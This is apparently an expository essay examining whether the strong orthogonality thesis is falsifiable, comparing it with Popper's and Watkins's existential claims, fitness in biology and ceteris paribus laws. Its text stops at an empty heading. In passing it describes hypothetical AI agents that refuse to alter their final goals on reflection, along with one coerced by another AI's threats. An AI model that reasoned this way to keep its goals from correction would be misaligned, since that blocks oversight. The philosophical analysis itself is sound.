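# Ceteris paribus hedges and the falsifiability of the strong orthogonality thesis

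## The strong orthogonality thesis and its tractability clause

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that, among possible minds, an agent's intelligence does not determine what it ultimately wants. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, such as an animal, a company or a computer program. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the name in 2012, and the thesis has since become a standard premise in arguments about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes are at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other.

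The orthogonality thesis has several versions. The strong one, due to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that an intelligent agent can have any tractable final goal, with no added difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. "Tractable" means, roughly, that someone could feasibly work out how to achieve it. This qualifier excludes some silly counterexamples, but critics suspect that it also excludes every serious one.

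Yudkowsky cares about the thesis because of its practical implications. He concludes from it that people can build a nice AI, but that they can also try and fail, in which case the AI will not decide to be nice of its own accord.

### Final goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. *Orthogonality*, on the site If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses carpentry as an example. You might learn carpentry because you need a table, while your neighbour learns it because they enjoy the work. You both do the same work, but only your neighbour has carpentry as a final goal.

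In this debate, intelligence means skill at achieving goals, whatever the goals are. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He distinguishes this from rationality in any richer sense, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be very good at working out how to get what he wants, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, would have preferred the word "efficiency" and kept "intelligence" only because everyone already used it.

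The thin definition matters because someone could instead define intelligence to exclude any being with a foolish final goal. The thesis would then be false by definition, but we would learn nothing about machines from that. As Yudkowsky points out, a machine able to build structures around stars in pursuit of paperclips has the same power whether or not a philosopher calls it intelligent.

### Bostrom's formulation

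Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that an agent with more or less any final goal could, in principle, have more or less any level of intelligence. His examples are an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, to calculate digits of pi forever, or to maximize the number of paperclips in the part of the universe it can reach. The paperclip maximizer became the stock example.

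Bostrom uses the phrase "more or less" to allow for exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. A goal also has to connect with the agent's decision-making, which takes processing power. And a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, take the repeated phrase as a sign that Bostrom was describing what we should typically expect to be possible, not stating an infallible principle.

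Armstrong writes more bluntly in *General purpose intelligence* that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and it is hard to see how an agent with that goal would have become intelligent. Other goals are too complex to use. An agent will not function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if writing down its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Armstrong therefore defends the thesis only for goals "of feasible complexity" that make no intrinsic reference to the agent's intelligence.

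Bostrom limits the thesis further in a footnote. It implies that most combinations of intelligence and final goal are logically possible, but not that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, even for someone who already knew how to make the agent intelligent. Logical possibility requires only the absence of contradiction, so the thesis could be true even if every paperclip maximizer needed a thousand times the computing power of an equally capable agent with a different goal.

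### The weak and strong forms

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, Yudkowsky opens with the claim that "there can exist arbitrarily intelligent agents pursuing any kind of goal". He then distinguishes a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. The weak form is that for any tractable goal, some possible intelligent agent pursues it. Making paperclips is tractable, for example, so an agent with that as its final goal is possible. The strong form, which he summarizes as "the agent is as tractable as the goal", adds that there is "no extra difficulty or complication" in the existence of such an agent beyond the computational tractability of the goal.

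A little notation makes the difference plainer. Let *U* be a function that scores outcomes, for instance by counting the paperclips in them, and let a policy π be a rule for choosing actions. An agent that wants a high *U* has two factual questions to answer. What score would result from a given policy π₀? And how can it search out a policy π whose score is high? Write *S*(*U*) for the difficulty of answering those questions, and *A*(*U*) for the difficulty of all the thinking that an agent with *U* as its final goal has to do, taking the best design available for the job. (The letters *S* and *A* are shorthand and not Yudkowsky's own.) Then:

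- weak form: if *S*(*U*) is manageable, some intelligent agent has *U* as its final goal;
- strong form: if *S*(*U*) is manageable, *A*(*U*) = *S*(*U*).

The words "best design available" matter because both forms of the thesis claim that at least one suitable agent is possible, so one unsuitable design refutes neither. Yudkowsky gives the example of AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. It would be hard to refit AIXI-tl to want large diamonds to exist in the world, but some other design may want them without difficulty. To refute the strong form, a critic needs a tractable goal that involves extra difficulty for every design.

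People have read "no extra difficulty" more loosely than its literal meaning of zero. In the comments under Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky proposed to count the thesis as true if a paperclip maximizer could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as advanced technologically. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the ratio of efficiencies approaches 1 as the agents grow more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if 50% efficiency were enough, though he would still have called that version very likely. The companion site to the 2025 book words the claim more softly still: pursuing a goal for its own sake is "almost never that much harder" than pursuing it for instrumental reasons. A measured efficiency gap of 10% would refute the thesis by the 95% standard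 but not by the 50% one.

### Why the thesis needs a tractability clause

Without a qualifier, the strong form would be false for uninteresting reasons. Yudkowsky shows this with an agent whose final goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of a digitized description of the quantum state of the universe equal 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns any digital data into a string of 512 bits. It was designed so that there is no known better way to get a chosen output than trying one input after another. The chance that a single random input gives 0 is 1 in 2⁵¹², and the agent has no way of recording the quantum state of the universe. However intelligent it was, the agent would make no progress, but neither would anyone else who tried, for whatever reason. It would therefore be odd to blame the failure on an incompatibility between intelligence and having that goal.

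Another of his examples is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. More computing power would not help, since no policy can achieve a self-contradictory goal.

Making paperclips, by contrast, is a tractable goal. If rich aliens offered a fortune for every paperclip, people would have no special intellectual difficulty working out how to make a great many. They would see that they needed wire and factories, and that they would have to keep growing food and eating in the meantime. So according to the strong form, an agent that simply wants paperclips need be no worse at getting them than one that makes them only for pay.

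Yudkowsky's tractability clause restricts the thesis to goals whose achievement an agent can feasibly compute. Armstrong's restriction instead excludes goals that are too complex to state or consult. The hash goal passes Armstrong's test because it takes one line to state, but it fails Yudkowsky's. In principle, a goal could also fail Armstrong's test and pass Yudkowsky's, if its description were enormous but some simple course of action happened to satisfy it.

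Yudkowsky admits only object-level search into *S*(*U*), meaning the work of finding which outward actions would achieve the goal. Agents with some goals, but not others, might have special trouble answering "How can I make sure that I go on pursuing *U*?" or designing a successor that would want *U* too. He counts such trouble as evidence against the thesis, so nobody may defend the thesis by adding it to the difficulty of the goal. He also sets aside some contrived goals, such as making paperclips for a final reason other than valuing paperclips, because they dictate how the agent must think as well as what it must bring about.

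### What the strong form denies

Under the strong form, an agent with a strange final goal need not be defective. In Yudkowsky's words, it need not be "twisted or complicated or inefficient or have any weird defects of reflectivity". Many people doubt the part about reflectivity, which is an agent's capacity to examine its own thinking. They think a mind that understood physics, economics and human psychology would surely notice that paperclips are pointless. Its builders would then have to give it a blind spot about itself to keep it making them, which would presumably make it less capable. If so, the strong form would be false, but the weak form could still be true because the impaired paperclip maximizer could exist.

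Yudkowsky replies that no blind spot is necessary. An agent whose actions depend on its estimate of how many paperclips will result can examine itself thoroughly. When it considers rewriting itself to care about something nobler, it estimates that fewer paperclips would result, so it leaves its goal alone. This is an argument for reflective stability, meaning that an agent keeps its final goal when it examines or modifies itself or builds a successor. The argument makes it plausible that the agent has no blind spot, but it does not show that the agent needs no more computation than its rivals.

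Christiano's doubts about the strong thesis have nothing to do with whether paperclips are pointless. He raised the possibility that some useful algorithms are fundamentally ways of optimizing an agent's own sensory inputs, and that using them for any other purpose takes up a constant fraction of the agent's resources. Agents with goals about the outside world would then be at a permanent disadvantage to agents that cared only about their inputs. This would count against the thesis because the loss of capability depends on an agent's final goals, unlike a burden on all agents, such as the need for memory.

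### Possible goals and likely goals

The thesis is about which goals AI systems could have, rather than which they will probably have. Yudkowsky describes it as a statement about the space of possible designs that includes nothing about what a human researcher would want to build. *If Anyone Builds It* similarly notes that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and that the thesis does not specify which. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) paraphrases Bostrom as saying that being very good at means-ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, including human welfare.

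The name can suggest a stronger claim, because statisticians often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible from two others: that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI, and that intelligence and goals are statistically independent. Its author suspected that many readers confused these claims and ran two small online polls. In one, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which used different wording, 10 of 13 chose options about theoretical possibility. The samples were too small, and the answers too sensitive to wording, to show how common the confusion is, but it also appears in the literature. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the thesis to assume an "absolute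 separation" of intelligence from values and rejects it as unrealistic, arguing that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That may well be true of organisms, but it would count against the strong form only if the same dependence held for every efficient design, including those that no evolutionary process produced.

Several authors use the label "strong orthogonality" for claims other than Yudkowsky's. Miller and colleagues define the strong thesis as the claim that more or less any intelligence level and final goal are compatible in any given environment, and the weak thesis as the claim that they are compatible in some environment. Their counterexamples to the strong thesis are agents that live among powerful rivals and rewrite their own goals to make credible promises and threats. Armstrong uses "strong" in passing for a claim about which agents can exist,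 in contrast to the more modest claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

The April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues against a different expectation, that a self-improving system will stay bound to some thin goal it picked up in training. It concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, and most of its argument is about which agents win out under competition. But it also suggests that an agent must keep using computation to translate "paperclip" into new terms as its understanding of physics improves, and this does bear on Yudkowsky's thesis. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes orthogonality in design, where builders can construct a system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one system can switch between arbitrary goals as it operates. Yudkowsky's thesis doesn't require this switching. From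 here on, "strong orthogonality" means only his claim.

### Could the thesis be wrong?

A statement is analytic if it is true because of the meanings of its words alone. The usual example is "every bachelor is unmarried", which no survey of bachelors could refute. A statement is empirical if its truth depends on what the world is like, so that observation bears on it. It is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation, as "all swans are white" rules out seeing a black swan.

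Yudkowsky intends the strong thesis to be empirical. He writes that it is not meant to be true "because of how we sneakily defined 'optimization problem' in the setup", and he restricts it to object-level search to guard against that. But the tractability clause may still make it unfalsifiable. Suppose that engineers build agents with some final goal *G*, and that every one of them turns out less capable than similar agents with other goals. A critic will call this the extra difficulty that the thesis rules out. A defender can answer that *G* was simply harder to achieve than anyone had realized, and that the clause covers it. If the clause always allows this answer, no observation could refute the strong thesis, and it tells us as little about the world as the claim that all bachelors are unmarried.

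## The charge that the thesis cannot be wrong

The complaint that the strong thesis cannot be wrong may mean that it is analytic, unfalsifiable or uninformative. These charges are easy to confuse because some statements, such as "All bachelors are unmarried", are all three. But "there is a mermaid somewhere" is unfalsifiable, since no search could rule out a mermaid somewhere else, and it is not analytic, since its truth does not follow from the meanings of its words. A hard theorem of arithmetic also rules out no observation, but mathematicians can learn a lot from it. Whether a statement is uninformative depends partly on what its audience wanted to know and what they already believed.

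### The argument for the charge

A careful critic could argue as follows:

1. The thesis covers only tractable goals.
2. The only sign that a goal is tractable is that capable agents with that final goal succeed in pursuing it.
3. So whenever such agents do badly, a defender can conclude that the goal was less tractable than it looked.
4. So the thesis amounts to the claim that capable agents can pursue the goals that capable agents can pursue.

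The charge depends on premise 2, the claim about the only sign of tractability. If there is another way to tell how hard a goal is to achieve, a defender of the thesis cannot attribute every failure to the goal's difficulty.

Suppose engineers build a series of agents whose final goal is to make paperclips, and each makes a third fewer than its builders expected. A defender might say that making paperclips was harder than it looked. The builders could test this by paying an agent that cares only about money for each paperclip it makes. If this agent makes the full number with the same resources, the difficulty of making paperclips doesn't explain the shortfall. The agents that want paperclips for their own sake must have some further difficulty, which the thesis rules out.

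Yudkowsky claims on Arbital that an agent with *U* as its final goal can be at least as good at achieving *U* as a superintelligent version of you would be if paid enough. Given this comparison and his rule that only object-level search counts towards a goal's difficulty, a defender of the thesis can't explain away every apparent counterexample by saying that the goal is harder to achieve.

Asking whether a hired agent could achieve a goal makes it harder for a defender of the thesis to blame the goal for a failure, but only where people can tell whether the agent has done the job. Yudkowsky includes niceness among the possible goals of an AI only to the extent that you could say how to be nice to someone if a billion dollars depended on it. People who disagree about what niceness is will also disagree about whether a hired agent has delivered it, so a defender has more room to blame the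 goal.

Even if premise 2 were true of every goal, that would not make the thesis analytic. Suppose doctors could detect a disease only by its rash. They could never find a case without the rash, so they could never refute the claim that every case has one. But the claim would still be about the disease, not the meaning of its name, and it might be false. Similarly, a lack of independent evidence about tractability could make the thesis untestable. To make it analytic, a defender would have to define a tractable goal as one that capable agents can pursue for its own sake.

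### Conceivable ways to be false

Yudkowsky intended the thesis to be empirical, but Christiano complained in the comments that the page offered no plausible way for it to be false. The only alternative it mentioned was inevitability, the view that AIs will end up with some particular goal however people build them, which he did not find plausible.

He then suggested some ways of his own that the thesis could fail, besides the one about sensory inputs. In one, a powerful agent is made up of many internal processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves at the expense of the agent's overall goal. An agent that wants something specific has to keep suppressing them. An agent that simply wants to expand its influence could spend less effort on this and let competition among the processes change its internal character, which would give it a permanent advantage.

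He also suggests that a complex goal may limit how much of an agent's machinery can be generic. The strong form seems to require that most of it be generic, like an accounts department that would work equally well in a paperclip factory or a hospital, but perhaps even quite small components have to reflect what the whole agent wants. Suppose an agent gives only a billionth of its storage to a description of its goal. If the description takes up a megabyte, a component needs a petabyte of storage to carry its own copy in the same proportion. Anything smaller must either work without the full goal or give up a larger share of its space. A simpler goal would reduce this problem.

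These stories may well be wrong, but they are not self-contradictory. Each describes a loss of capability that affects agents with some final goals but not agents with others. That loss would remain even if everyone agreed on how hard the goal was to achieve. So the thesis, as Yudkowsky states it, is not analytic. Christiano thought the particular stories mattered less than the general point that nobody really understands how such agents would work.

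### Which goals count as goals

A defender could also make the thesis trivially true by refusing to count any troublesome goal as a goal. Geraschenko (2016) raised this problem on Arbital in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonality*. He suspected that people defend the thesis in a true but useless sense, then apply it in a useful but implausible one without noticing. He asked whether arbitrarily powerful agents could have circular preferences, or the goal of maximizing paperclips or phlogiston, the substance that early chemists wrongly believed escaped from burning things.

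Proponents of the thesis had told Geraschenko that "goal space" excludes circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea. Someone with these preferences might pay a penny for each swap until the money ran out, which does not look like the behaviour of a powerful agent. Geraschenko replied that a better understanding of intelligence would probably exclude other goals too. If goal space contains every goal that our current understanding does not exclude, the thesis is probably false. If it contains whatever goals powerful agents can have, the thesis is "tautological" and distracts people from finding out what those goals are.

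Yudkowsky answered that circular preferences did not matter much. All the arguments he knew of that depend on orthogonality still work for agents with noncircular preferences, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would both still be possible. He also thought phlogiston and paperclips should get the same answer.

Yudkowsky's own statement of the thesis, which is about functions that score outcomes, provides a better reply to the dilemma. No such function can represent circular preferences, because tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than cocoa, and cocoa higher than tea. This exclusion doesn't depend on observing any agent or on the current state of research. A function that counts units of phlogiston is still valid, although every policy scores zero. So goal space need not mean either of the things Geraschenko suggested, as long as defenders keep to the definition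 when a goal proves awkward.

Geraschenko had brought up circular preferences mainly to attack an argument for the thesis. Yudkowsky points out on his page that if minds can differ in a million bits, then a claim that "some mind has property P" has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ chances to be true. Geraschenko compared this to arguing that some integer must have two different prime factorizations because there are so many integers. No integer does, and he thought there were probably theorems showing that great cognitive power restricts an agent's goals.

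Yudkowsky conceded that the size of the space does not complete the argument and would prove far too much if it did. He relied instead on stronger arguments, such as the one from reflective stability, which do not support circular preferences. A further comment on the page objected that reflective stability shows only that agents will try to keep their goals, not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so. This is a fair objection to using the argument to defend the strong form, which requires the agents to be as powerful as their rivals.

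### Which minds count as intelligent

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a similar looseness in the word "intelligence". They examine a common argument that AI threatens human existence. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each.

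In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", Müller and Cannon argue that superintelligence is human-like general intelligence on a larger scale, and that humans can step back from a goal and ask whether it is worth pursuing. They think the orthogonality thesis holds only for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, and general intelligence to a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war.

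Müller and Cannon also imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. According to the usual stories about dangerous AI, it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it supposedly could not consider that some things are more important than winning at Go. They ask why a system that can think beyond the game far enough to consider murder would not also see the relevance of reflecting on its goals.

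In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that a superintelligent Go player could certainly consider such thoughts but might not accept them. Greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the claim that killing all humans is worse than sparing them, other things being equal, is false too. Häggström doubts that any aspect of intelligence serves no goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental.

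It is hard to see what he would accept as a counterexample, since even a gift for moral reflection could serve the goal of being good. But even if he is right, the strong thesis is not true by definition. Defining driving skill without mentioning destinations does not guarantee a road to every town. Similarly, someone can define intelligence as skill at achieving goals, whatever they are, and still find that agents with some goals acquire that skill more easily than agents with others. Christiano's scenarios all use this thin definition.

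Müller and Cannon object that the thesis is irrelevant to the argument about existential risk, though they think it is true of instrumental intelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* likewise calls the bare possibility claim "so weak it has almost no practical relevance" but insists that it could still be false. Researchers might discover some property of intelligence that perfectly predicts some property of motivation, and any physical law would have looked just as unlikely to someone guessing at it long before its discovery. The paper therefore criticizes the thesis as uninformative while conceding that it is neither analytic nor certain.

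At another point, Häggström's reply does come close to making the thesis true by definition. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a brilliant paperclip maximizer could not see that preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and switch. Häggström answered that an AI that did so would never have had paperclips as its goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you come across something worthier". If defenders may always redescribe the goal afterwards, nothing an agent does could count as abandoning a final goal on reflection.

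He sometimes accepts that a goal has changed. In another of his examples, a more powerful AI orders the paperclip maximizer to care about ecosystems instead. The other AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it obeys. The maximizer obeys, and Häggström counts this as a real change of goal because obeying served the old goal. He redescribes the goal only when an agent switches for reasons that don't come from the old goal, but those are the cases that would be evidence against him.

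Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity". His answer to Lindenfors assumes that stable final goals are possible. They might not be if objective moral truths exist, sufficiently intelligent agents can discover them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, so he accepts that the thesis could be wrong.

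He also reports a suggestion from Armstrong that allows the thesis to fail by degrees. Armstrong treats an agent's goal as a point that may move as the agent reflects. The point can come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and always ends up in the same place if the Tall Order is true. There could also be an intermediate number of resting places, which would leave designers some freedom but less than the thesis implies.

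To test any of this, researchers would have to establish an agent's goal before it started to reflect, for example from how they built it or from its past choices. They would also have to avoid changing their description of the goal to fit what the agent did next.

### Failed agents and possible agents

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure tractability, what a goal is and who counts as intelligent, observation might still be unable to refute the thesis because of its logical form. The weak form is the claim that for every tractable goal, some possible agent pursues it. If a thousand laboratories failed to build an agent that wants paperclips, the claim could still be true, because the next laboratory might succeed.

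The philosopher Karl Popper used falsifiability to test whether a theory belongs to empirical science, and he held that bare claims of existence fail this test. A forum thread, *Karl Popper summoning demons*, quotes his example, the theory that some sequence of Latin elegiac couplets makes the Devil appear when pronounced in the right way at a certain time and place. A lifetime of failed recitations would not refute this theory, although one appearance of the Devil would verify it.

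In *Between Analytic and Empirical* (1957), Watkins extended the point to statements that combine "all" with "some". One of his examples is "every substance has some solvent". Dissolving a lump of gold confirms this, but failing to dissolve it does not refute it, because a solvent may turn up later. Watkins concluded that such statements are compatible with any finite set of observations. He also insisted that they are not analytic. "Every substance has a solvent" contradicts the falsifiable hypothesis "gold is insoluble", which an analytic statement could not do.

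The weak orthogonality thesis has content, even though no number of failed agents would contradict it. It contradicts the hypothesis that intelligent agents can care only about their own sensory inputs, and a single agent that cared about diamonds would refute that hypothesis.

The strong form is even further from a decisive test. In terms of hired agents, it is the claim that for every tractable goal *U* and every hired agent *h*, there is a possible agent that has *U* as its final goal and does at least as well at *U* as *h* does with the same resources. Observing one paperclip maximizer would not settle this claim even for paperclips. If it did well, someone might later hire a better paperclip maker, and if it did poorly, someone might later build a better maximizer.

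Watkins's remedy is to limit the search. If there is a mermaid in a certain region and you explore all of it, you will find her. If you can explore only a random tenth of the region, your chance is 0.1, and it approaches zero as the region grows without limit. Similarly, years of failure cannot refute the claim that a disease has a cure, but they can refute the claim that three years' hard research will find one. "Everybody has a mother" is testable, unlike "Everybody has a soul-mate", because we know where to look for a mother by tracing a person's life back to an umbilical cord.

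A limited claim about agents might be that, among neural networks of a given size and training budget, some network with paperclips as its final goal makes at least 95% as many paperclips as the best network hired to make them. If researchers search all the networks in this class and find no such network, the claim is false. If they can try only a sample, finding none is weaker evidence against the claim.

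However, the thesis does not imply the limited claim, because the paperclip maximizer that would make the thesis true might lie outside the class. A defender could therefore drop the limited claim and keep the thesis. Doing so once or twice would be reasonable, but someone who did it after every failure, for larger and larger classes, would resemble the researcher in Watkins's paper who never gives up on finding a cure and holds as an article of faith that one exists. Watkins thought such pig-headedness is sometimes good for science.

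Hempel (1958), in *Empirical Statements And Falsifiability*, replied that some statements of this form are falsifiable, either alone or together with a universal hypothesis. Suppose that if an efficient paperclip maximizer is possible at all, a certain training method will produce one. Together with the strong thesis, this assumption implies that the method will work. If the method fails, either the thesis or the assumption is false. Hempel also disputed Watkins's claim that evidence could never count against such statements. Under Hempel's theory of confirmation, any evidence that supports a statement's negation counts against the statement, even if it does not refute it.

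A theory can be unfalsifiable for a long time without being worthless. *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* gives the example of atomism, whose supporters for most of its history described atoms as too small for anyone to detect. That was a weakness, but it did not make atomism equivalent to belief in the invisible spirits of nineteenth-century séances. The thesis could also be refuted by a mathematical proof, and Watkins's argument does not apply to that kind of refutation. A theorem can cover infinitely many designs at once, so a proof of the sort Geraschenko hoped for could refute a claim that no series of experiments could.

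### The parallel with natural selection

Critics of Darwin made a very similar charge. *Contra Nora Belrose on Orthogonality Thesis Being Trivial* replies to one critic's claim that the thesis is trivial, false or confused. A commenter on the post pointed out that "what survives, survives" is trivial too, and asked whether that is a valid argument against evolution.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* traces the dispute to Herbert Spencer's slogan "survival of the fittest". If the fittest organisms are by definition those that reproduce most, the slogan means only that organisms with more offspring have more offspring. Biologists sometimes encouraged this complaint by defining fitness that way. C. H. Waddington, for example, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation. The charge against the strong thesis has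 the same form, with "tractable" in place of "fit" and success in pursuing a goal in place of survival.

Robert Brandon in 1978, and Susan Mills and John Beatty in 1979, gave what became the standard reply. They treated fitness as a propensity, a tendency that something can have without showing it. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, and an organism may be well equipped to reproduce but be killed by a falling tree before it has offspring. Fitness is then distinct from actual reproduction and can help explain it. Pence and Ramsey describe this as a solution to the "tautology problem", which is that fitness cannot explain evolutionary outcomes if it is defined by them.

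However, the reply does not make the general principle of natural selection empirical. If being fitter means having a propensity to leave more offspring, then by definition the fitter organism will probably leave more. The philosopher Elliott Sober accepts that the principle is a necessary truth but argues that it still explains things. Popper at first dismissed the theory of natural selection as unfalsifiable pseudoscience, but later considered it scientifically respectable even though untestable.

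The strong thesis is less open to this charge than the principle of natural selection because it compares two agents. Suppose that a goal's tractability is a hired agent's propensity to achieve it. This definition does not imply that an agent with that final goal will do as well. It would imply this only if it referred to the propensity of the agent with the final goal, as premise 2 in effect requires.

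Biologists still need a way to measure a propensity other than simply counting offspring. In the encyclopedia's example, they estimate the relative fitness of two populations as 7 to 3, but the populations have equal numbers of offspring in the next generation. The estimate may have been wrong, or it may have been right and chance intervened. If past counts are their only evidence of fitness, they cannot tell which, because chance may also have produced the old 7-to-3 ratio. They need to examine how well the organisms suit their surroundings. Researchers whose paperclip maximizer performs worse than expected have the same problem, and need evidence about paperclip-making that does not come from paperclip maximizers.

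The propensity that constitutes fitness has also proved hard to define. Brandon compares an organism that has two offspring every year with one that alternates between one and three. Both average two a year. But if each generation lasts a year and the descendants keep to the same pattern, the tenth generation has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members in the steady line and 3⁵ = 243 in the other. So the definition has to account for variation as well as the average, and more variation is sometimes an advantage.

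One response is to say that the fitter organism leaves more offspring "other things being equal". The encyclopedia objects that the list of exceptions may be endless, since every reproductive strategy provokes counter-strategies from competitors. Brandon settled for a formula with an unspecified function, which biologists can fill in only after they know the details of the case. If defenders of the strong thesis left a similar blank in their definition of tractability and filled it in only after seeing how an agent had performed, they would deserve the charge of triviality.

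## Hedged laws and the choice between falsity and triviality

Like the strong thesis, many generalizations in economics, biology and psychology have a qualifier that might excuse every exception. They hold only *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "other things being equal". Philosophers call them hedged laws, or ceteris paribus laws, and disagree about whether anyone can test them.

According to the law of demand, the price of a product rises if demand for it increases while supply stays the same. Suppose a wet spring doubles the demand for umbrellas but factories make no more of them. The price of umbrellas will probably rise, but it might not. Earman and Roberts (1999) point out in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that sellers may not know about the extra demand, many people may behave irrationally, or a natural disaster may disrupt the market. The government might also have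 capped the price.

Economists keep the law because they can still use it to explain past prices and predict future ones. They hedge it to study a few influences at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* (2011) credits Alfred Marshall with popularizing the phrase "ceteris paribus" in economics. He wrote in 1890 that economists put inconvenient causes "in a pound called Caeteris Paribus", like stray animals. The causes are still active, but economists ignore them for the time being.

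Generalizations about physical objects can need hedges too. A thread breaks if you hang too heavy a weight from it, but not if a magnet supports the weight. You could add "unless there is a magnet", but somebody could also support the weight by hand.

### Lange's dilemma

The philosopher Marc Lange (1993), in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos*, illustrates the difficulty with a heated metal bar. According to the law of thermal expansion, a bar of length *L*₀ whose temperature changes by Δ*T* changes in length by

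Δ*L* = *k* · *L*₀ · Δ*T*,

where *k* is a constant for each metal. A steel bar one metre long grows by about 1.2 millimetres when it becomes 100 degrees hotter. But it may not grow that much if someone is hammering one end inward, or if a rigid case encloses four of its six sides. Even these exceptions have exceptions. If the hammering is gentle and the bar lies on a frictionless surface, the bar will slide along instead of shortening.

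Lange describes a dilemma in stating this law. Without a hedge, the law is false, because some hammered bars do not obey it. Unless someone can specify which factors are relevant, adding a hedge such as "in the absence of other relevant factors" seems to make the law empty, no better than the claim that the relation "holds when it holds". Similarly, Earman and Roberts point out that the hedged law of demand may mean only that the price will rise unless it doesn't. Reutlinger and Unterhuber (2014), in *Thinking about Non-Universal Laws*, describe the task as finding a hedge that excludes enough to make the law true, but not so much that the law becomes analytic.

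Lange thought that scientists can escape the dilemma because they share an understanding of what counts as a disturbance. Other philosophers have defended hedged laws in other ways.

The strong orthogonality thesis seems to face the same choice between falsity and triviality. Goals like the one in Yudkowsky's hash example would make it false without its tractability clause, but the clause may make it trivial.

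### Hempel's provisos

Lange attributes the dilemma to Hempel's 1988 paper "On Provisos". Earman and Roberts think that Lange and many others have misread the paper, and that Hempel was writing about what physicists must assume when they apply a theory, not what they must add to its laws to make them true.

An astronomer who uses Newton's laws to predict the motion of planets assumes that no significant force acts on them except their gravitational attraction to each other and the sun. Hempel called this kind of assumption a proviso. If a strong magnetic force were also acting on a planet, the prediction would fail, but Newton's laws could still be true, because the second law relates a body's acceleration to the total force on it, including any magnetic force.

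Earman, Roberts and Smith (2002), in *Ceteris Paribus Lost*, add an argument for keeping the proviso separate from the laws. Physicists use Newton's theory to calculate how small a magnetic force must be before they can ignore it. They could not do this if the theory's laws were true only in the absence of magnetic forces.

The proviso can be a single condition instead of an endless list. Hempel wondered how an astronomer studying two bodies could rule out even "telekinetic, angelic, or diabolic influences", and found it was enough to require that the total force on each body equal the gravitational force from the other. This condition interested him because it contains the theoretical term "force", so Newton's theory alone does not imply any prediction in purely observational terms. This makes it harder to test a theory by its predictions, which already depend on auxiliary hypotheses.

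Earman, Roberts and Smith treat the metal bar in the same way. The equation for its expansion is exactly true if there are no external stresses on the bar's boundary, which excludes both the hammer and the rigid case. Lange's list looked endless only because he avoided the vocabulary of physics. But Earman and Roberts doubt that economists, or other scientists outside fundamental physics, can state laws without exceptions in their own vocabulary. They conclude that the success of these sciences must depend on something other than hedged laws.

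The distinction between a law and its application also matters for the strong thesis. Suppose engineers try to build a paperclip maximizer, but it makes few paperclips because its power supply is faulty. The engineers assume that the power supply works when they use the thesis to predict what their machine will do, so the thesis itself needs no clause about power supplies. But the tractability clause is part of the thesis. Defenders who blame the power supply accept that the thesis covers the goal and dispute only the test, while those who say the goal was intractable deny that the thesis covered it.

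### Exclusive and comparative hedges

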